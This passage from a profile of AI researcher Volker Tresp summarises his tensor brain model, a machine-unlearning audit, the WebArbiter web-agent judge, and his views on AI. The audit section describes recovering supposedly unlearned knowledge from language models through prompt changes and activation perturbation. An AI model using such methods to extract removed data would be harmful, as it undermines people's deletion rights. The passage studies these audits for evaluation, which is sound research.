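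Another test used objects that the model had already encountered. In the most informative part, the model had to predict a label of "young" or "old" that the researchers had assigned at random, which it could do reliably only by recognizing the individual object. The version that fed back the most probable candidate was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 76.5% without feedback. But the test images were distorted copies of the training photographs, and recognizing those is much easier than recognizing the same dog in a new place.

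The memory tests mostly measured storage. Given the index of an old scene and the correct objects in it, the model recalled their classes, colours and activities perfectly and the right relation 90.4% of the time. Given only the scene, its first guess at an object was correct in 37.1% of cases, but its top ten guesses nearly always included a correct one. When the researchers removed the indices for individual objects, recall of an object's basic class fell to 41.2%, which supports their view that a memory needs to represent individuals, not only kinds of thing.

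They also compared the model's semantic memory with RESCAL, and note that a 2019 study by Ruffinelli and others had found RESCAL competitive with newer methods. In recalling relations between specific objects, the two models were almost equal, at 90.4% and 90.1%. Given only the classes, such as "dog" and "person", the tensor brain put the right relation first 49.7% of the time and RESCAL 26.1%.

In a last experiment, the model trained on 2,000 photographs with human labels, then on 2,000 unlabeled ones for which it produced its own labels. Its average accuracy on new objects rose from 74.8% to 75.1%. The gain is tiny, but the model's labeling mistakes did no harm overall.

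### Claims about the brain

These results all come from a computer program that labels pictures. The claims about the brain are hypotheses, and the paper supports them with earlier findings from neuroscience, not with new recordings or experiments on people.

Tresp and colleagues identify the representation layer with the "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes selected information available to all parts of the brain. For the index layer, they point to cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. Some cells there respond to very different pictures of the same person or landmark, and sometimes to the written name. Teyler and DiScenna had already proposed in 1986 that the hippocampus stores an index to each event. After a long controversy, this is now one of several accepted theories.

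These parallels make the model plausible, but they would also fit other models with a shared workspace and an index. The model uses equally strong connections in both directions between two units, which is not typical of the brain, but dropping this requirement reduced performance by only about 1%. The researchers leave open whether an index is a single neuron or a large group. They also acknowledge that little is known about how the brain could create a new index and connect it to so many other cells quickly enough to store an event as it happens.

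The model produces simple statements one symbol at a time, and Tresp and colleagues also propose that human language might have evolved from this kind of inner speech. They have no experiment to support this.

### Measurement, quantum theory and language models

The most recent version of the theory compares drawing a label to a measurement in quantum physics, which produces a result and also changes the thing measured. In *Bayes or Heisenberg*, Tresp, Li and colleagues (2025) show that in certain cases one can rewrite the quantum equations with ordinary probabilities, and that a series of approximations then leads to the tensor brain's formulas. They consider it more plausible that the brain uses something like these approximations than that it maintains real quantum states.

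The comparison suggests two ways to update the state after a label. In a standard quantum measurement, the result replaces the old state, so the order of two measurements matters. The tensor brain instead adds the label's embedding to the old state, so the order of the labels does not change the final sum. Tresp and colleagues tested the effect of order on 10,000 ImageNet images, using a measure that is 0 when order has no effect. It was 0.572 when labels replaced the state and 0.037 when they were added.

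This tests the equations, not human thought. Psychologists became interested in quantum models partly because the order of questions affects people's answers, but the version that Tresp and colleagues prefer largely loses this effect for labels of a single object. Order still matters between objects, where the model uses the context layer, so it can distinguish "John likes Mary" from "Mary likes John".

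In return, the preferred version offers a link to Bayesian reasoning. In a special case, adding the embedding gives the same result as Bayes' rule. When the model can use only the symbols it already has, the two results differ, and the exact Bayesian calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out, while the tensor brain's remains manageable.

Tresp and colleagues also compare the theory with today's language models. A symbol in the tensor brain corresponds to a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, and both systems feed each output back in before producing the next. The researchers liken the tensor brain's memory to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives relevant documents along with a question. However, the tensor brain reconstructs memories from embeddings rather than looking up stored text.

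## Recent research on foundation models and his public views on AI

### What the group studies now

Tresp's group has moved much of its work to foundation models. According to MCML, the team still studies temporal knowledge graphs but now combines them with language models, and it increasingly works on multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text. Its long-term aim is to better understand human-level intelligence.

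Many of the group's papers from 2025 and 2026 are about agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Memory-R1 trains agents to manage and use a store of memories. Other papers cover long videos, explanations of a model's predictions, and simulated quantum programs that learn to balance a pole on a cart. Group members also test how robust the safeguards of AI models are.

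By July, MCML had listed 24 entries for Tresp's group for 2026. He co-wrote 16 of them, nearly always as last or second-to-last author. He is also the last author of an audit of machine unlearning led by Haokun Chen, and of a paper led by Yao Zhang and Shijie Tang on WebArbiter, a model for judging web agents. Given his place in the author lists, these papers are a better guide to his group's research than to his personal views.

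### Is deleted knowledge really gone?

Language models learn from web text that includes personal data and copyrighted work. European data protection law gives people the right to have their data removed, but retraining a large model without the data costs too much. Machine unlearning instead adjusts the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

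They used three sets of questions. The first was about Harry Potter, for a model that other researchers had trained to forget him. The second was about invented authors, whose biographies a model had learned for the test. The third was about real public figures, whom models learn about in their general training.

The unlearning method called gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the correct answers less probable. Rejection tuning teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. Preference-based methods train it to favour a made-up answer over the true one, or just to avoid the true one.

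Chen and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge, mostly by changing the prompt, such as by adding related questions with their answers. They also developed ActPert, a technique that alters the model's internal activity while it answers. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer that it contained in the right order.

Before unlearning, the language model Llama 3 scored 0.794 on the public figures. After rejection tuning on 30 people, it scored 0.456, but a changed prompt raised this to 0.805, so the training had evidently hidden the knowledge without removing it. Gradient ascent cut the score further, to 0.274, and ActPert raised it to 0.538. On Harry Potter, the score fell from 0.973 to 0.568 and recovered to 0.779.

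Unlearning worked much better on the invented authors. After a model had unlearned ten of them, its scores fell from 0.73 to between 0.21 and 0.27, and no audit raised them above 0.32. Chen and colleagues attribute this to having the exact text from which the model had learned these facts, which developers rarely have. Gradient ascent also damaged the model, which output a string of Ts when asked what one author's father did for a living.

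In one example, which needed no special technique, the Harry Potter model was asked for the headmaster of Hogwarts and answered that no such character existed, but it identified Albus Dumbledore as the headmaster when asked who he was.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. One set had only 16 questions, so a single answer could change the score by six points. Chen and colleagues conclude that preference-based methods resist audits better than refusals do, but one such method left Llama 3 with a score of 0.869 on the public figures, higher than before unlearning. They also call a smaller model, Phi-3, more resilient to audits. But all 12 unlearned versions of Phi-3 scored above the original before any audit, so unlearning had probably removed little for an audit to recover.

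They also do not report how a model that had never learned the facts would score under the same audits, which would show how much an audit can produce by itself. This matters because Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that one class of audit, soft token attacks, is too powerful to verify unlearning. Haokun Chen also led that study, without Tresp. The earlier audit includes a soft token attack, but simple prompt changes recovered more in the Harry Potter and rejection tuning tests, so the audit's main finding does not depend on that attack.

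Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that considerable knowledge can remain even when unlearning appears successful by standard measures. Wei, Niu and colleagues used knowledge graphs in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) to show how a deleted fact can survive through related facts. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo wrote in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (July 2026) that checking whether unlearning works was still an open challenge. A company that uses unlearning to answer a deletion request therefore cannot yet be sure that the data are gone.

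### A judge for web agents

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that compares a web agent's possible next steps before the agent takes one. The agent may be unable to undo a mistake such as submitting the wrong form, and judging only the final result would be too late to prevent it.

WebArbiter receives the task, a text version of the current page, the steps taken so far and two possible next actions, each with the agent's reason for it. It writes principles that suit the task, compares the actions against them and picks the better one. Earlier judge models gave either only a score or a verdict based on a checklist, which can fail when a page changes.

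Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an open language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it on about 30,000 pairs of actions. For roughly a third of these, OpenAI's model o3 wrote explanations for WebArbiter to imitate. On the rest, WebArbiter learned by reinforcement, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This second stage maximized:

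average reward − β × distance from the model after the first stage

The number β controls how closely the model keeps to the style of reasoning it learned from o3. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting judgments "auditable" because people can read the reasons. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so it does not ensure that the written reasons produced that verdict.

For the main test, they collected 1,150 situations from four sets of web tasks, each situation with one correct action and four wrong ones. A judge succeeded only if it preferred the correct action to each of the other four, which would happen 6% of the time if it chose by coin flip. WebArbiter succeeded in 74.6% of cases, averaged over the four sets. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general model from 2025, scored 65.5%, and WebShepherd, the best earlier judge built for this purpose, scored about 43%.

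WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from Mind2Web, the set that was also the source of all its training data, where it scored 89.5% and GPT-5 scored 62.4%. On the other three sets, WebArbiter averaged 69.6% and GPT-5 averaged 66.5%, and GPT-5 scored higher on one of them. That is still a good result for such a small model.

The principles mattered most on unfamiliar websites. A version that learned to explain its choices without the principles scored even higher on Mind2Web, at 94.3%, but below 45% on each of the other sets. Zhang and colleagues found that this version tended to make up plausible justifications after the fact.

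They also used WebArbiter to guide a working agent by choosing among five proposed actions at each step. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate was 47.0%, compared with 40.7% under WebShepherd and 31.9% without a judge. The last two figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. WebArbiter cannot process images or page layout, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only in English.

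### Tresp on language models and the human mind

Tresp sets out his views on AI most fully in an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, where he co-leads a working group. The platform published the interview in German in its 2024/2025 progress report and in English as *AI research*. The report came out alongside the platform's conference in Berlin, which took place on 30 September 2025 according to *KI & WIR*, an event notice from the German science news service idw. The interview may have taken place some months earlier.

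In the interview, Tresp names two recent breakthroughs. The first came in 2012, when neural networks with many layers proved far more powerful than those with a single hidden layer. The second was generative AI, especially language models, whose abilities surprised even experts. He argues that nobody explicitly trained these models to write code or to reason approximately. These skills seem to have emerged from the size of the models and the variety of their data, though researchers do not fully understand how.

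This fits early language models better than recent ones, since developers now train models directly for reasoning and programming. DeepSeek, for example, used reinforcement learning to improve R1's reasoning. But direct training does not explain how the models represent what they learn, so he is right that much remains unexplained.

He was enthusiastic about language models from the start. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT is "a milestone in AI research"* (2023), he called the technical successes "phenomenal" but noted that the systems still made mistakes. *Große Sprachmodelle*, a white paper by Löser and Tresp from his working group that year, was more cautious, arguing that the models represent logical connections only through similarity and therefore lack ability in logical reasoning and mathematics. That judgment is now out of date, and by 2025 Tresp thought that the newer "reasoning models"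 seemed able to form hypotheses, reject them and try others.

He still considers the human brain far more efficient than AI systems, since it uses less than 100 watts and learns from a fraction of the data. The energy comparison depends on what one counts, because a developer can train a model once for millions of users, while each person has to learn separately. The data comparison is stronger, although a child also takes in years of sights and sounds that word counts leave out.

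Tresp thinks AI can advance through compressed models, better algorithms, chips modelled on the brain, and AI-generated training data, not only through ever larger models. WebArbiter supports this view only in part. It is small and performs well, but it learned from explanations written by a stronger model, which had to be built first. Wolfgang Wahlster, a German AI researcher quoted in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*, expects small models combined with symbolic methods to serve industry with far less energy, but he still prefers large models for general question answering.

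The interviewer also asked about studies suggesting that language models learn a huge collection of rules of thumb, while people use more efficient mental models. Tresp answered that we know surprisingly little about how people think, but he regards mental models as important. A mechanic can look for a fault in a car because they have a model of how it works, and a doctor has a similar understanding of the body. Tresp considers it an open question whether language models can form such detailed models, or ever will.

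But he does not treat human thought as purely logical either. People often decide by intuition and find reasons afterwards, and deep thought may consist mainly of simulating different situations. If so, relying on rules of thumb does not by itself distinguish machines from people. A better test would be whether a language model can handle a fault unlike any in its training data, as a good mechanic can, though even success would not show that it reached the answer in the same way.

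Because of this uncertainty, he asks whether it makes sense to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) before we understand how human intelligence works. He adds that people often give language models tasks that no human could solve without aids, which makes human ability an awkward standard. His doubt is reasonable if AGI means a machine that thinks as people do, but if it means one that can do most human work, researchers can measure progress without a theory of the mind.

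In an older, undated interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Tresp himself described a practical test of this kind. He said one way to recognize "strong AI" was the Turing test, in which a person questions a computer and tries to tell whether it is human. The result depends only on the computer's answers, not on how it produced them. He added that most experts thought strong AI was still a long way off, but he was discussing assistants such as Siri and Alexa at the time, so the remark is poor evidence of what he thinks today.

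### Control, proof and human judgment

Tresp sees clear limits to generative AI in safety-critical systems. Self-driving cars and aircraft must react extremely fast, work reliably and use little energy. He says generative models can help with voice commands or mission planning, but classical or hybrid systems still lead in fast, low-level control.

He gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A language model produces its output piece by piece, which takes time, and its errors are hard to predict. The rolling mill network he worked on in 1991 was a hybrid in this sense, since it stayed close to an engineering formula where data were missing. However, the contrast between generative and classical systems leaves out neural networks that recognize objects or estimate a quantity without generating text or images. These can be fast enough for control, so the objections to using language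 models there do not apply to machine learning in general.

He points to logic-based AI for verification, or proving that a system meets its specification. Someone who checks the logic of a railway signal box must be able to trace and prove every statement, so the false statements that language models sometimes invent would be unacceptable.

This division is less sharp when a generative model writes proofs for a computer to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote such proofs for three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into a formal language.

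In this kind of work, a generative model proposes the steps and a separate program checks each one by fixed logical rules. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects it, so a hallucination wastes time but does not make the finished proof wrong. Tresp is therefore still right that the final check must be logical, but generative models can now do much of the work that leads up to it. The same method could help to verify signal boxes, though people would still have to check that the formal description matches the real tracks and signals, because a correct proof about the wrong description would not prevent a crash.

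He also puts rigour ahead of generative ability in clinical statistics, because doctors need reliable conclusions about whether a treatment causes an improvement.

Tresp told The Decoder in 2023 that when language models are used in sensitive areas, people should check the results and make the final decision. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg points out in *AI in Europe* that this only works if the person knows enough to spot a mistake, and warns that students who rely on AI to write code may lose the skills they need to check it. Human review is also too slow for a system that must react within a fraction of a second, which is a good reason to prefer methods that engineers can test or prove in advance.

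In the older interview, he said that most AI applications of the time posed no threat. His examples of danger were a vehicle that overlooks a child, unfair recommendations, personal data in the wrong hands, and systems that patronize or manipulate people. No public statement by him was found on catastrophic risk from AI, specific AI legislation or a pause in development, and it is unclear whether he has signed any open letter on these subjects. This lack of evidence does not indicate a position either way.

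### What he wants for German research

Tresp says that many well-trained graduates leave Germany for Zurich, London or North America because they find better careers and research conditions there. To keep them and attract others, he wants significantly more professorships, well-equipped research centres, and better access to the powerful chips that AI research requires. He also wants start-ups to have easier access to venture capital, faster founding procedures and less bureaucracy.

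Tresp sees Germany's best opportunity in industrial AI, because the country is already strong in machinery, cars and manufacturing. He also spent most of his career in this field. In 2023 he put more emphasis on European language models, arguing that American and Chinese technology companies controlled the existing ones and that smaller firms needed free or cheap access. His working group called for an open German data set that companies could use commercially in a second white paper, described in MCML's *White Paper* (2023).

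Other German researchers share much of this diagnosis. In *AI in Europe*, Marius Lindauer of Leibniz University Hannover also criticizes low investment and bureaucracy, and adds that German culture is too risk-averse. Katharina Morik of TU Dortmund also calls for more computing power and long-term positions. Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt, who directs a European research programme with Tresp, puts more emphasis on systems that need less computing power.

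Tresp, Morik and the others all work in the field that would receive the money, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it would be well spent. Tresp does not say how much should be spent or what should come first if the budget cannot cover everything. The choice matters because more professorships might not keep graduates who leave for higher salaries in industry, and more venture capital would do little for those who want a university career.

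Tresp says the overall goal should be "responsible, peaceful and humane AI". He does not explain what this would rule out, or whether "peaceful" excludes military research.
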